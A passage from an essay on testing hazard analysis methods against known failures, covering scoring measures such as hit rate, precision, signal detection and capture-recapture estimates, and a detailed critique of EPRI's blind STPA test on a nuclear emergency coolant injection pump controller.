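Judges agree more when they sort items into fixed categories. In *RECALL-MM* (2025), a dataset of consumer product recalls, human annotators classifying hazards reached 0.80 on a version of kappa for several judges, and a language model reached a kappa of 0.91 against the human labels. Organisers could therefore get better agreement by reducing the key to categories such as "software" or "maintenance", but they would lose the detail that makes a finding useful.

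In the mining truck test, one expert accepted at least one of the top three hypotheses in nine of the 12 cases, and the other did so in four. The agents' hit rate was therefore 75% or 33%, depending on the expert, even though both experts had the same written scale. They agreed on seven cases, and chance would give five, so kappa is (7 − 5) / (12 − 5), or about 0.29. The second expert accepted nothing that the first had rejected, so the two seem to have differed mainly in how strict they were. Practice on a separate event, with discussion of borderline findings, might have brought them closer.

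A mechanical rule would remove the disagreement but could measure the wrong thing. Seegers and colleagues also checked whether the agents had named a file that the engineers' fix changed, and found that they had in ten cases. In three cases, the agents named a correct file or module, but neither expert accepted any of the explanations. In another case, both experts accepted an explanation although none of the named locations matched.

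Language models cost less than human judges, and sometimes agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *SafeBuild-Bench* (2026), a test about hazards on construction sites, the model judge and the humans agreed on 90.0% of hazard judgements, compared with 88.3% between two humans. But agreement can be lower on stricter questions. Qiu and colleagues found that their automatic judge agreed with human experts 94% of the time on whether an answer signalled a hazard, but 83% on whether it named the direct cause. These percentages are not corrected for chance. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which concerns STPA by language models, an independent model judge reached a kappa of only 0.39 over 270 judgements. Organisers who want to use a model judge should first compare it with two human judges on a sample of findings from their own test.

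### Hits, false alarms and signal detection

With the matches settled, the basic measures are simple. A hit is an entry in the key that the analysts found, and a miss is one they didn't find. Real findings are all those that are not false alarms. Then:

hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

precision = real findings / all findings

Researchers who study human error have borrowed signal detection theory, which comes from experiments where a person has to say whether a trial contained a signal or only noise. Besides hits, misses and false alarms, the theory uses correct rejections, which here are errors that the analyst did not predict and did not occur.

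In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber asked students to predict the mistakes people would make when buying a chocolate bar from a vending machine. Observers had watched 75 purchases and seen nine types of error. One group of 36 students used SHERPA, in which the analyst checks each step of a task against a list of error types. Another 36 used TAFEI, in which the analyst looks for wrong moves that the machine allows in each of its states. A control group of 36 had only general training about human error. Both the SHERPA and TAFEI groups had more hits than the control group. The SHERPA group had more hits than the TAFEI group but also more false alarms, and Stanton and Baber warn that "crying wolf" too often could ruin a method's credibility.

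In a second experiment they combined all four counts into a sensitivity index between 0 and 1. If H is the hit rate and F is false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections), the index is equivalent to a formula in course notes from the University of Birmingham:

S = 0.5 + (H − F) / 2

Someone who guesses at random has equal H and F on average, so they score 0.5. A second measure is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve.

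Suppose there are 100 possible errors in a procedure and ten of them occur. An analyst predicts 20 errors, including eight of the ten. There are 8 hits, 2 misses, 12 false alarms and 78 correct rejections. H is 0.80, F is 12/90 or 0.13, S is 0.83 and d′ is about 1.95. These scores look good, yet the precision is only 8/20, or 40%. Hulme, Stanton and Walker, in *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*, used another summary of the four counts, the Matthews correlation coefficient, and found weak to moderate validity for the risk assessment method in their title. Writing the counts as h, m, f and c, in the order above, the coefficient is:

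MCC = (h × c − f × m) / √((h + f)(h + m)(c + f)(c + m))

It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance performance, and this analyst scores 0.50. Researchers have also used signal detection to evaluate STPA.

The weak point is the number of correct rejections. Stanton and Baber obtained it by subtracting the other three counts from a theoretical maximum, which someone has to choose. The next table shows how the scoring of the same 20 predictions changes when the organisers divide the possible errors more coarsely or more finely.

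| Possible errors | Correct rejections | F | S | MCC | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 80% | 40% |
| 100 | 78 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 80% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 978 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 80% | 40% |

The analyst's score improves when the organisers think of more errors that nobody predicted and nobody made. People might agree on a maximum number of possible errors for a vending machine, which has few buttons, but there is no obvious maximum for the ways a chemical plant could hurt someone. Hit rate and precision are therefore better measures for a known-failure test.

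### Why false alarms are hard to count

Precision is hard to measure, since a finding that matches nothing in the records may still be correct. The vending machine study largely avoids this problem because people make small errors often. If buyers make a certain mistake once in 20 purchases, the chance of never seeing it in 75 purchases is 0.95 to the power of 75, or about 2%. Serious accidents are much rarer. Suppose a hazard causes an accident once in 1,000 years of operation, and the organisers have ten years of records from each of 20 similar plants. The chance that the records contain no such accident is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82%. An analyst who correctly identified this hazard would probably be marked as having raised a false alarm.

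Ecologists have a similar problem when they fail to see an animal at a site. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026) explains that they estimate the chance of detecting a species separately from the chance that it is present, so they don't treat every failure to see it as proof of absence. To do the same with a hazard, we would need to know how often it causes accidents, and we usually don't know that for a hazard that has never caused one.

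The answer key can also be incomplete. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a test that scored a language model's links between hazards and losses against the examples in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. For a radiation therapy machine, the model seemed to produce too many links, but some of the extra links were correct and missing from the handbook. For instance, the handbook did not link unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to radiation with physical injury to a non-patient.

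Some testers use cases with no accident to count false alarms. Qiu and colleagues included 448 sports videos in which nothing went wrong. GPT-5 raised the alarm in 28% of them when asked to describe the situation, and in 59% when asked whether there was danger. For Doubao-Seed-1.8, the figure rose from 13% to 88%. This is good evidence that the wording of a question can produce warnings. Doubao-Seed-1.8 also scored 88% on the accident videos when asked about danger, and its false alarms make that score much less impressive. An accident-free history is weaker evidence of safety for a plant than for a sports clip, because a plant runs for decades and a clip ends after a few seconds.

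In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) don't score hypotheses against an answer key, arguing that this underrates plausible hypotheses missing from the key. They gave language models the facts of 988 cases, including safety investigations, without the conclusions. A language model judge then compared whole sets of hypotheses in pairs. The researchers also anonymously entered the hypotheses drawn from the original expert documents, which came second in the safety cases, behind one of the models. This is a sensible way to find out whose hypotheses look most worth investigating, but it can't show whose are true, and a known-failure test is supposed to avoid relying on what looks plausible.

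A more modest solution is to have engineers who know the system sort the unmatched findings. Some are impossible given the design, such as acid siphoning back through a pipe that enters above the highest possible liquid level and has an air gap. The engineers can confirm others by calculation or on a test rig, and will have to leave the rest undecided. If a team submits 30 findings, of which 12 are real, 6 are impossible and 12 are undecided, its precision is between 40% (12/30) and 80% (24/30). That range is wide, but reporting only the 40% would treat the 12 undecided findings as false.

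### Long lists and vague findings

Because false alarms are so hard to count, a study may report only hits, which lets a team score well by listing many findings. If each finding independently has a 2% chance of matching the cause of an accident by luck, a list of 20 has a 33% chance of containing a match, and a list of 200 has a 98% chance. Vague findings are even more likely to match, since "the software may behave incorrectly" fits part of almost any accident that involves software.

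One remedy is to limit the length of the list. Seegers and colleagues counted only the top three hypotheses for each incident. A HAZOP is meant to be exhaustive, so it is better to let each team finish and then nominate, say, the ten findings it would act on first.

The test can measure how well a team ranks hazards as well as whether it finds them, which is useful because no company can fix everything at once. In the warfarin study, the FMEA group listed 72 risks, marked 42 of them for further analysis and gave 12 of those the highest risk rating. A tester who knew the real causes could report the hit rate for all three lists. If a cause appears among the 72 but not among the 42, the team thought of it and then set it aside. The tester should also compare the team's ranking with a random order. In the mining truck test, the more lenient expert accepted the top hypothesis in seven of nine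 cases, while a random order would have put an acceptable hypothesis first in 4.7 cases on average. For the stricter expert, the ranking did no better than a random order.

Organisers can penalise vagueness by having the judges also compare each finding with the answer key for an unrelated accident. "Operator error" will match entries for both the acid tank and a train crash, so it should score nothing, or at most half a point. "The controller resumes from an out-of-date level after manual operation" will match only the acid tank entry.

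A generic checklist is a useful baseline. Someone who has never seen the system writes 20 lines such as "a sensor gives a false reading" and "maintenance staff leave a safety device switched off", and the judges score it like any other list. If the checklist gets six hits out of ten and a three-week HAZOP gets seven, the HAZOP has added very little by this measure. The result would also suggest that the matching rule is too lenient.

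### What a few events can show

If a team finds the cause of the only event in a test, its hit rate is 100%, but a team that usually finds very few causes could get the same score by luck. The exact 95% interval contains every true hit rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. Its lower end is the rate at which a result this good would occur only 2.5% of the time. With one event, the chance of a hit is the true hit rate, so the interval runs from 2.5% to 100% and rules out almost nothing. The lower end rises to 48% for five hits in five events and to 69% for ten in ten.

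For larger samples, testers often use the Wilson interval. If p is the observed hit rate, n is the number of events and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, report that hospital FMEA teams had listed the types of failure behind 13 of 22 reported incidents. That is a hit rate of 59%, with a Wilson interval of about 39% to 77%, so the teams might typically miss anywhere from about a quarter of such incidents to well over half. Evaluators need hundreds of cases to get a narrow interval. When experts checked 300 test cases for *ICAT* (2026), a test of AI risk prediction based on real incidents, a majority approved the input material in 278 of them, which gives a Wilson interval of 89.1% to 95.1%.

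These calculations assume that the events are independent. If ten of 22 incidents come from the same faulty valve, a team that thinks of the valve gets ten hits for one idea, and the true uncertainty is greater than the calculated one. For the same reason, finding five causal factors of one accident is not the same as finding the causes of five accidents.

When two teams analyse the same events, an exact McNemar test compares their methods using only the events whose cause one team found and the other missed. If the methods are equally good, either team is equally likely to be the one that found the cause. Suppose that, out of 20 events, both teams find the cause of nine, neither finds the cause of five, and only the HAZOP team finds the cause of the other six. The hit rates are 75% for HAZOP and 45% for FMEA. If the methods are equally good, the chance of all six going to the same team is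 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold. With five events instead of six, it would be 0.0625, so a significant result requires at least six such events, even when the same team found them all. If the FMEA team finds one cause that the HAZOP team missed, the HAZOP team must find at least eight that the FMEA team missed.

A test with only five events therefore cannot reach the threshold. It can still be useful, because a single miss can reveal a serious gap in a method. But finding "no significant difference" between two methods on five events does not show that they are equally good.

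### Estimating what both teams missed

Hit rates describe only hazards that have already caused events. For a rough idea of how many others remain, organisers can use the overlap estimate that Caseley and colleagues applied to the two MOD contractors' logs. Its formula follows from a short argument. Suppose there are N hazards, the first team finds n1 of them, the second finds n2, and m are on both lists. If the teams search independently, the second should find about the same share of the first team's hazards as of all hazards. So m / n1 is about equal to n2 / N, which gives:

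N = n1 × n2 / m

The SWIFT group in the warfarin study listed 61 risks and the FMEA group 72, and each list contained fewer than half of the other's risks. If we take 30 as the overlap, the formula gives 61 × 72 / 30, or about 146 risks. The combined list has 103, so about 43 would be on neither list. If stricter judges found an overlap of 20, the estimate would rise to about 220. Potts and colleagues did not make this calculation, and their matches were not always one to one, so the figures are only illustrative, but they show that the estimate is as sensitive to the matching rule as the hit rate is.

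Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose a plant has 100 hazards, and 40 of them are of a kind that neither team would think of. Each team independently finds half of the other 60, so each finds 30, and 15 of those are found by both. The formula gives 30 × 30 / 15 = 60, which leaves out the other 40. A milder version of the same error happens whenever some hazards are easier to find than others. If both teams have an 80% chance of finding each of 50 easy hazards and a 20% chance of finding each of 50 hard ones, the estimate is about 74 instead of 100.

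The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one team is good at finding component failures and the other at finding unsafe interactions between working parts, because their lists will overlap less than independent lists would. This could have happened with SWIFT and FMEA.

Small numbers also cause problems. When the analysts' findings don't overlap, the formula divides by zero. A standard correction, Chapman's estimator, uses (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 instead. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies it to a case where one reviewer found nothing and another found 12 defects, and gets a total of 12. This implies that the second reviewer missed nothing, although the first reviewer contributed no information to support that conclusion. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable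 estimates in software inspection, and most hazard analyses don't have the budget for that many.

A known-failure test can check the estimate. Suppose two teams each list 40 hazards and share 32. The formula gives a total of 50, so each team has found 80% of the hazards, and only two, or 4%, are missing from both lists. If the answer key contains ten independent causes, both teams should miss the same cause less than once on average. If they both miss the same four, the odds against this happening by chance are more than 2,000 to 1, so the teams very probably share a blind spot. Part of the gap may also come from bias in which events are available for the test.

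## The blind test of STPA on a nuclear coolant injection controller

In September 2013, a team from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) described a blind test of STPA to the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts. Two researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had studied the controller of an emergency cooling pump that had once shut itself off during a routine test. They did not know what had happened, but their list of possible causes included the one the plant had named as the root cause. The meeting transcript shows that a different judge could have scored the same list as a miss.

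### How the pump shut itself off

The controller is part of a high-pressure coolant injection system, which supplies water to a boiling water reactor in an emergency. A steam turbine drives a pump that delivers about 5,000 gallons a minute. The steam passes through three valves to reach the turbine. The steam admission valve opens when the system is needed, and the trip and throttle valve can cut off the steam if there is a problem. The digital controller moves the governor valve, which regulates the turbine's speed.

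After a run, the controller closes the governor valve only when the turbine slows below a reset speed, apparently about 100 rpm. At the next start, it waits for an enable signal, which a limit switch sends when the steam admission valve is 17% open. Until that signal arrives, a protective trip makes the controller close the governor valve if the turbine reaches 1,000 rpm, because a turbine that speeds up when nobody has asked for water probably has a leaking steam valve.

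The event happened during a surveillance test, in which operators start the system as they would in an emergency.

| Stage | Steam admission valve | Turbine speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Closed but leaking | About 700 rpm | The turbine has not slowed to the reset speed, so the governor valve is still wide open |
| Operators press the start button | Begins to open | About 700 rpm | The control room shows water flow but not turbine speed, so nobody knows the turbine is turning |
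| More steam reaches the turbine | Less than 17% open | Reaches 1,000 rpm | The enable signal has not arrived, so the trip is still active and the controller closes the governor valve |
| The valve keeps opening | Reaches 17% open | Falling | The enable signal arrives too late |

The operators tried to start the system two or three times, and it shut itself off every time. According to Bruce Geddes, the control engineer who presented the case for EPRI, earlier maintenance work had left the turbine rolling.

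The system shuts itself off if the turbine reaches 1,000 rpm before the valve is 17% open, which is when the enable signal arrives. Suppose the turbine gains 500 rpm between the moment the operators press the button and the moment the signal arrives. If the turbine starts from a standstill, it reaches only 500 rpm in that time, and the system starts normally. If it is already turning at 700 rpm, it reaches 1,000 rpm before the signal arrives, and the system shuts off. John Thomas, one of the two MIT researchers, told the advisers that this shutdown normally can't happen, because a turbine starting from zero can't reach 1,000 rpm in time. Tests that began with a stationary turbine would therefore never have revealed the flaw.

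Geddes said that everything had behaved exactly as its designers intended. Dennis Bley, one of the advisers, replied, "Except for the steam admission valve." Thomas answered that the designers knew valves leak, and that this was one reason for having three of them. People were surprised that the controller's logic turned a leak into a shutdown. Both men are right, but Bley's point matters for comparing methods because Thomas's 2018 slides present the event under the heading "No Component Failures", while an FMEA could well have included a row for a leaking valve.

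### The test

Geddes had attended an STPA workshop at MIT as a sceptic two years before the meeting. Thomas, who worked in Leveson's laboratory, gave a presentation there. Geddes later asked Thomas and another MIT researcher, Blandine Antoine, for help learning STPA. Thomas asked for an example to work on, so Geddes gave them a block diagram of the injection system but did not tell them about the event.

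About three days later, they returned a list of things that could make the system misbehave. On a conference call, Geddes and Ray Torok of EPRI told them to stop because the list contained the root cause. Geddes told the advisers that he "was shocked."

The plant stated that the root cause was the enable signal from the limit switch coming too late. Its engineers bypassed the switch, so an emergency start command now enables the controller immediately. Geddes acknowledged that one could focus on other flaws, but the plant had chosen this one.

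### From the diagram to the list

The analysts began with the losses they wanted to avoid, which in STPA can include lost electricity generation as well as injury. They then listed the hazards that could lead to those losses. Thomas agreed with Geddes that a hazard list typically has five to ten entries at most. The third hazard, H3, was equipment operating beyond its limits.

Next they drew the control structure, with the operator at the top, the flow controller below and the governor valve at the bottom. Downward arrows are commands, and upward arrows are feedback. The controller receives the governor valve's position, the turbine speed, the water flow and the enable signal. The operator receives the water flow but not the turbine speed.

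The diagram has four control actions, and EPRI's example works through the third, "increase governor valve position". To describe a hazardous control action, the analyst has to give the source, behaviour, control action and context. For example, the flow controller (source) provides (behaviour) a command to open the governor valve further (control action) during an accident when the turbine is already spinning too fast (context).

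The analysts considered STPA's usual five behaviours for this command, starting with the controller giving it. For each behaviour, they made a table with one row for every combination of circumstances. The plant is either operating normally or in an accident. The governor valve is too open, too closed or about right, and turbine speed and water flow each have three similar states. The enable signal is either present or absent. Each table therefore has 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 rows.

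In each row, the analysts decided whether the situation was already hazardous and whether the command would be. For the first behaviour, the rows fall into groups like these:

| Turbine speed | Water flow | Enable signal | Would opening the governor valve further be hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | Any | Present | Yes, because it could damage the pump or turbine |
| About right | Too high | Present | Yes. The flow is already hazardous and would probably get worse |
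| Too low | Too high | Present | Potentially, although Geddes at first thought this combination was impossible |
| Any | Any | Absent | The controller does not respond |

Geddes's disagreement with Thomas about the third group shows why such a table is useful. Geddes saw no way for a slow turbine to produce too much flow. Thomas told him that valves leak and shafts break, and that Geddes was relying on assumptions that might not hold. An analyst who starts from a list of known faults can easily skip a combination that looks impossible, but filling in the table requires a reason for dismissing it.

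The last group covers 54 rows, half the table. Geddes suggested treating it as one special case, to avoid handing system designers a stack of spreadsheets. But this group contains the event, since the trip closed the valve before the enable signal arrived. An analyst who merges the rows without examining them closely might miss the circumstances that led to the shutdown, so the merged case needs as much thought as any of the others.

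In the second part of STPA, analysts look for flaws that could produce each hazardous control action. They use a generic diagram of a control loop labelled with typical flaws, such as a sensor that works badly or feedback that arrives late. Geddes thought this part was probably harder than the first because it takes more judgement and experience. In the test, the analysts asked what could delay the enable signal. They listed a limit switch that was misaligned or set to respond at too large an opening, a steam valve that opened too slowly, and a late command from the plant's emergency system. EPRI ended the test when it saw the limit switch on the list.

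### Scoring the list

Thomas's slides show 14 possible causes from the analysis. Five concern the enable signal, five the water flow signal and four the governor valve's position signal. The investigation supports at least five causal factors, so an answer key for the event could look like this:

| Causal factor | Is it among the 14? | Could the analysts have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| The enable signal comes too late, because the switch responds only when the valve is 17% open | Yes | Yes, because the diagram includes the switch |
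| A leaking steam valve leaves the turbine turning before the start | No | Yes, by asking what happens if the valve leaks |
| The governor valve stays open because the turbine has not slowed to the reset speed | No | Only if they knew about the reset rule |
| The 1,000 rpm trip is active before the enable signal and takes priority over a real demand for water | No | Only if they knew about the trip |
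| The control room does not show turbine speed | No | Yes, because their own control structure lacks this signal |

The hit rate is 100% if the answer key contains only the plant's root cause, and 20% if it contains all five factors. Leaving out the two factors that depend on the controller's internal rules raises the latter to one in three. The diagram in the slides labels the valves, limit switch and speed sensor, but doesn't give the 17%, 100 rpm or 1,000 rpm settings. If the analysts had nothing more detailed, they could not have worked out that the turbine might win the race.

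A strict rule that required the whole chain would make the result a miss, because the 14 causes do not include the rolling start or the race with the trip. It is harder to say what an engineer would have changed after reading the list. "Limit switch set too high" names the part that the plant later bypassed, so the finding could earn a 4 on the five-point scale from the mining truck test, which counts as correct. But an engineer might have checked the switch, confirmed that it responded at 17% as specified, and seen no reason to change it, since a late signal looks harmless to someone who does not know that the turbine may already be turning. A judge who expected that outcome would give the finding a 3, for naming only a contributing factor, and the only event in the test would become a miss.

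The slide also lists the late signal under a hazardous control action that is nearly the opposite of what happened. In that action, the controller opens the governor valve further during an accident when the turbine is already running too fast. In the actual event, the controller closed the valve when the operators wanted it open. It isn't obvious how a late enable signal would make the controller open the valve further. Geddes told the advisers that the analysis had also identified closing the governor valve at the wrong time as hazardous, so the analysts may have connected the late signal to the right danger elsewhere. On the slide alone, they deserve credit for finding the cause but not for identifying what it would lead to.

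During the meeting, Thomas and Geddes said much more about the leak and the missing speed display than appears on the slide. Thomas pointed out that STPA analysts look for feedback that operators need and don't have, "like in this case". That describes the method fairly, and the analysts may have written such a finding before they learned the answer. But remarks made after everyone knew the answer can't count toward the score, because the missing display is obvious to anyone who knows what happened.

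The score also depended on which root cause the plant named. If it had named the leaking valve, or the trip's priority over a demand for water, the same 14 causes would have scored zero. The investigators had reasonable grounds for any of these choices, since repairing the leak, changing the trip or sending the enable signal earlier would each have prevented the shutdown.

### How much the hit is worth

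A single hit is compatible with any true hit rate from 2.5% to 100%, so we learn almost nothing from the test about how often STPA finds the causes of real events. The test could still show that STPA can find a cause like this one, but to judge that we need to know how hard the cause was to find.

The plant's root cause was probably not very hard to name. The controller has four feedback signals, and the slide lists five general faults for a signal: it may be missing, delayed, incorrect, too infrequent or not precise enough. That makes 20 entries, including "the enable signal is delayed", and someone who knew nothing about turbines could write them all in ten minutes. In STPA's favour, a systematic method is supposed to make people work through every signal in this way, and nobody seems to have done so when the plant bought the controller. But a generic checklist would also have matched the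 root cause, and EPRI did not report testing one. The MIT analysts did add the possibility that the switch was set too high, which a checklist wouldn't have included.

EPRI's method of judging the list also made a match more likely. Geddes knew the answer, received the list and decided with Torok that it matched. Neither of them told the advisers about a written rule for what counted as a match, or about a second judge who did not know which method had produced the findings. They also ended the analysis as soon as they saw a match, so the analysts could fail only by running out of time or ideas. The analysts took about three days, so their attempts were limited, but stopping there left EPRI without a finished list to check for false alarms. Geddes said the list contained more than the one matching item, but did not say how many of the other items described real problems.

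The analysis was also incomplete. Geddes said the team had not systematically analysed all the control actions and had stopped at the third because the aim was to demonstrate the method. A full report would have run to 500 or 600 pages. A complete STPA of this system would therefore take longer than three days, and comparing that figure with a HAZOP that takes several weeks would unfairly favour STPA.

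The analysts' experience may also have helped. Thomas was helping to develop STPA and had written a thesis that included ways to shorten its tables. A plant that has its own engineers trained in STPA will get less experienced analysts, and perhaps a lower hit rate. Thomas and Antoine probably also knew that there was something to find. Thomas described the project to the advisers as a blind study to see if STPA could find the accident, and said that he and Antoine would have loved to know about the event beforehand, "but Bruce wouldn't tell me". Their packet covered only the system that had failed, so they didn't have to choose which of a plant's many controllers to examine.

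EPRI also selected an event that suited the method. Geddes introduced it as an example "where nothing failed", and accidents of that kind are the main reason Leveson gives for using STPA. A test on a component failure, such as a cracked pipe, might have made STPA look less effective.

These are serious weaknesses, but the test is still better evidence than most of what people cite for STPA. The analysts worked from a conceptual diagram, without the event report, and pointed to a switch that the plant found only after its cooling system had repeatedly shut itself off.

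### Whether the other methods had the same test

A later set of slides, *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, lists the EPRI case as a "Blind study to test multiple methods" and includes the question of which methods can identify the accident. Readers could easily conclude that several teams received the same diagram and only the STPA team found the cause. That result would be much more important than a single success because it would compare STPA with other methods on equal terms.

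The NRC transcript does not support that reading. EPRI's 2013 report on hazard analysis for digital controls covers several methods, including FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP, STPA and purpose graph analysis, but Geddes and Thomas spoke only of STPA when they told the advisers about the blind test. Neither mentioned a team that had applied another method to the injection system without knowing what happened. Geddes did say that neither a design FMEA nor fault trees would show how the shutdown happened, but he already knew the answer and was judging what other people would have missed.

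The judgement may be correct, but it isn't obvious. Geddes had explained earlier in the meeting that FMEA worksheets are designed for one failure at a time. That is a limitation when an accident needs two failures, but this one needed only a leaking valve and a controller that worked as designed. An FMEA team could have written "steam admission valve leaks" and traced the effects through a turning turbine to the trip. They would have needed to know about the trip and think about its timing, which many teams would not have done. Finding out how many would require giving the diagram to some FMEA teams.

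David Blanchard, who built the fault trees for EPRI, said that the one for this system stopped at the hardware that the digital controller operates, where another method took over. The race between the trip and the enable signal takes place inside the controller, below the point where the tree ended. In principle, analysts could have continued from "no water on demand" to "governor valve closes", then to "turbine reaches 1,000 rpm before the enable signal", and finally to "turbine already turning". The tree's failure to show the cause therefore reflects where the analysts stopped more than a limit of fault trees.

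EPRI did continue a fault tree into the control system for another event, and there the older methods did well. At a plant cooled by large circulating water pumps, technicians were replacing a failed communication module when one of them dropped a screw. The screw shorted out the backplane, the board the modules plug into, and disabled a second module. Half of the control system then lost contact with the other half. The valves on the affected pumps closed, as they were designed to do without a signal. Too few pumps were left to keep the plant running, and it shut down.

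Blanchard's fault tree produced minimal cut sets that paired the communication modules and showed that losing two of them could stop enough pumps, despite the redundancy. EPRI's design FMEA, done by people with 30 years' experience, had not listed a failed backplane. The team then tried HAZOP, with a facilitator from Rolls-Royce who had to explain the method at least twice. They identified the backplane when they asked what would happen without a carrier signal.

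This event shows that fault trees and HAZOP can help engineers see how a control system's architecture defeats its redundancy. But the HAZOP analysis was not a blind test. EPRI had already evaluated the shutdown with a researcher from the utility, and Geddes said the team tried HAZOP to see if another method might find the event that the plant had reported. People who know that two modules failed together will look hard for something that could disable both. The HAZOP result therefore deserves less weight than the STPA result. Because the two methods were tested on different events, the results also don't show which would have done better on the same one.

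### The advisers' objections

John Stetkar, another member of the committee, called the table of control actions a truth table, a list of every combination of conditions, and said that safety analysts had been making those for 30 years. Stetkar objected that somebody still has to decide whether each row is hazardous, and that with "12 billion combinations" the analyst will have lost interest by number 38.

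The number is exaggerated for this controller but not for a large plant. Each new variable with three states triples the number of rows, so 21 such variables give about 10 billion. Thomas replied that analysts can shorten the tables a great deal. If the flow is too high, for example, the position of the governor valve may not matter, so many rows can be merged into one. Thomas had reduced this table to about seven rows. He also described a Brazilian nuclear engineer who worked through a 200-row table in two days and enjoyed it because he always knew what to do next. The engineer considered this very little work compared with an FMEA of 3,000 to 10,000 pages.

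Stetkar accepted that the tables could be shortened but warned against automating the process too much, because some differences between rows matter. The 54 rows without an enable signal are an example.

Stetkar also thought the example was too easy. It was a single system with a simple control, and designers of diesel generators had learned 50 years earlier to bypass this sort of protection during an emergency start. The controller's designer lacked that experience. This is probably the most damaging objection to the test. If an experienced engineer would have spotted the problem in an hour without any formal method, then finding it shows only that STPA can make up for some missing experience. That would still be useful, since the people who designed and bought this controller evidently needed the help. EPRI could have checked whether experienced engineers would find the problem without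 a formal method by giving the diagram to a few who work on diesel generators.

Stetkar's broader advice was not to treat any method as a crutch. Thomas agreed, and accepted that a person makes the final judgement on each row. He argued that STPA gives that person more guidance than a fault tree, where the analyst can choose between an AND gate and an OR gate but gets little help with what to put underneath. He also pointed out that the table is only half of STPA, and that the second half, where the limit switch turned up, looks nothing like a table.

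Another of Thomas's claims was weaker. Bley had noticed that the five behaviours resembled HAZOP's guide words. Thomas agreed, but said that they came from control theory and that no unsafe command could fall outside them. This may be true, but a set of categories can cover every case, as "works" and "doesn't work" do, without helping anyone notice the important one.

EPRI's examples all involved controllers that continually adjust something in response to feedback. Charles Brown, who chaired the meeting, was more concerned with functions that act once, such as shutting down the reactor, and that rely on several independent channels. Thomas replied that STPA analysts would question whether the channels really were independent, preferably before anyone built them. Geddes suggested that showing two controllers had no hazardous influence on each other might satisfy the independence requirement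 even if they shared information. "Never make me agree with that," said Brown. The test cannot settle this disagreement, because the injection controller is a feedback system and the event did not involve independent channels.

### What followed

At the same meeting, Torok said that before the project moved on to training, EPRI's advisers wanted more demonstrations to convince them that STPA did what the team said.

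EPRI had also concluded from its research that no single method was good enough for digital controls. Blanchard proposed dividing the work between methods. Analysts would use a fault tree, possibly with a functional FMEA, to get from the plant's safety functions to individual valves and pumps, and to identify what the digital system must not do to them. They would then treat those behaviours as the losses in an STPA of the digital system, and add any failures they found that were missing from the fault tree. Bley disliked any suggestion that separate groups would do the two parts, because somebody has to understand how the whole system fits together.

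Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, developed a combined method of this kind, called Hazard and Consequence Analysis for Digital Systems (HAZCADS), and then passed it to EPRI to refine and validate. EPRI later briefed an NRC subcommittee on a wider systems engineering framework for digital equipment, and Brown, again the chair, introduced it as a fast way to take risk into account.

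The injection system shows what combining STPA with a fault tree could add. In an invented example, the fault tree for "governor valve closed on demand" contains only a mechanical fault, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per start. An STPA team then adds the scenario in which the turbine is already turning. The controller's logic is the same every time, so it needs no failure probability. If the steam valve leaks badly enough to cause this scenario in 1 in 100 starts, the total probability of failure rises to about 11 in 1,000. The original tree would look just as precise as the corrected one but understate the probability by a factor of about 11. The improvement depends on the STPA team thinking of the turning turbine, which is not among the 14 causes on the slide. Knowing how often analysts find such scenarios is therefore just as important when the methods are combined.

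In the NRC's 2021 trial of STPA, every group found real flaws. The 59 participants were regulatory staff, not developers of the method, which addressed one weakness of the EPRI test. But Thomas wrote the report on the trial, so someone with a stake in STPA was again describing its success. The report also notes that participants experienced in other hazard analysis methods had dealt with those methods' limitations, which may have made them more open to an alternative.

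The paper's suggestions go well beyond finding hazards. It suggests that the NRC could streamline the instrumentation and controls chapter of its standard plan for reviewing reactor safety, because STPA connects the analysis closely to the regulations, and that the NRC could use STPA to simplify its guidance on digital controls. A regulator might reasonably want both, since an analysis that links each command to a requirement is easier to review. But such an analysis can still leave out the turning turbine, so these suggestions need separate evidence about what STPA analysts miss.

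A 2025 study of the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland did not supply that evidence either, because it compared the results of STPA with the plant's existing risk model rather than with actual events. The comparison could not reveal a hazard that both had missed.

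## Scores against collections of incidents in process plants and hospitals

EPRI's test covered only one event, so it couldn't show how often a method finds a real cause. Hospitals and chemical companies keep records of many incidents, and a few researchers have compared hazard analyses with them. The studies that report a percentage give figures between 55% and 68%, but they count different things, so the similar figures don't establish a consistent finding. None of the studies gave an unfamiliar system to analysts who knew nothing of its history.

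### Judging what a method would have found

Suokas and Pyy collected 51 descriptions of disturbances and accidents from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 incidents from the FACTS data bank. They considered HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis and the management oversight and risk tree (MORT). In action error analysis, the analyst goes through an operator's tasks and asks what happens if each step goes wrong. MORT is a ready-made chart of questions about an organisation's safeguards and management.

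Evaluators took each description as a record of what had really contributed to the incident, and decided which of these contributors a plant-wide analysis would have identified. Nobody ran the methods on the plants for the study. The overall validity was 0.55, meaning that the evaluators expected the methods to find 55% of the contributors. It was 0.66 for physical factors, 0.49 for human factors, and 0.33 for management and information.

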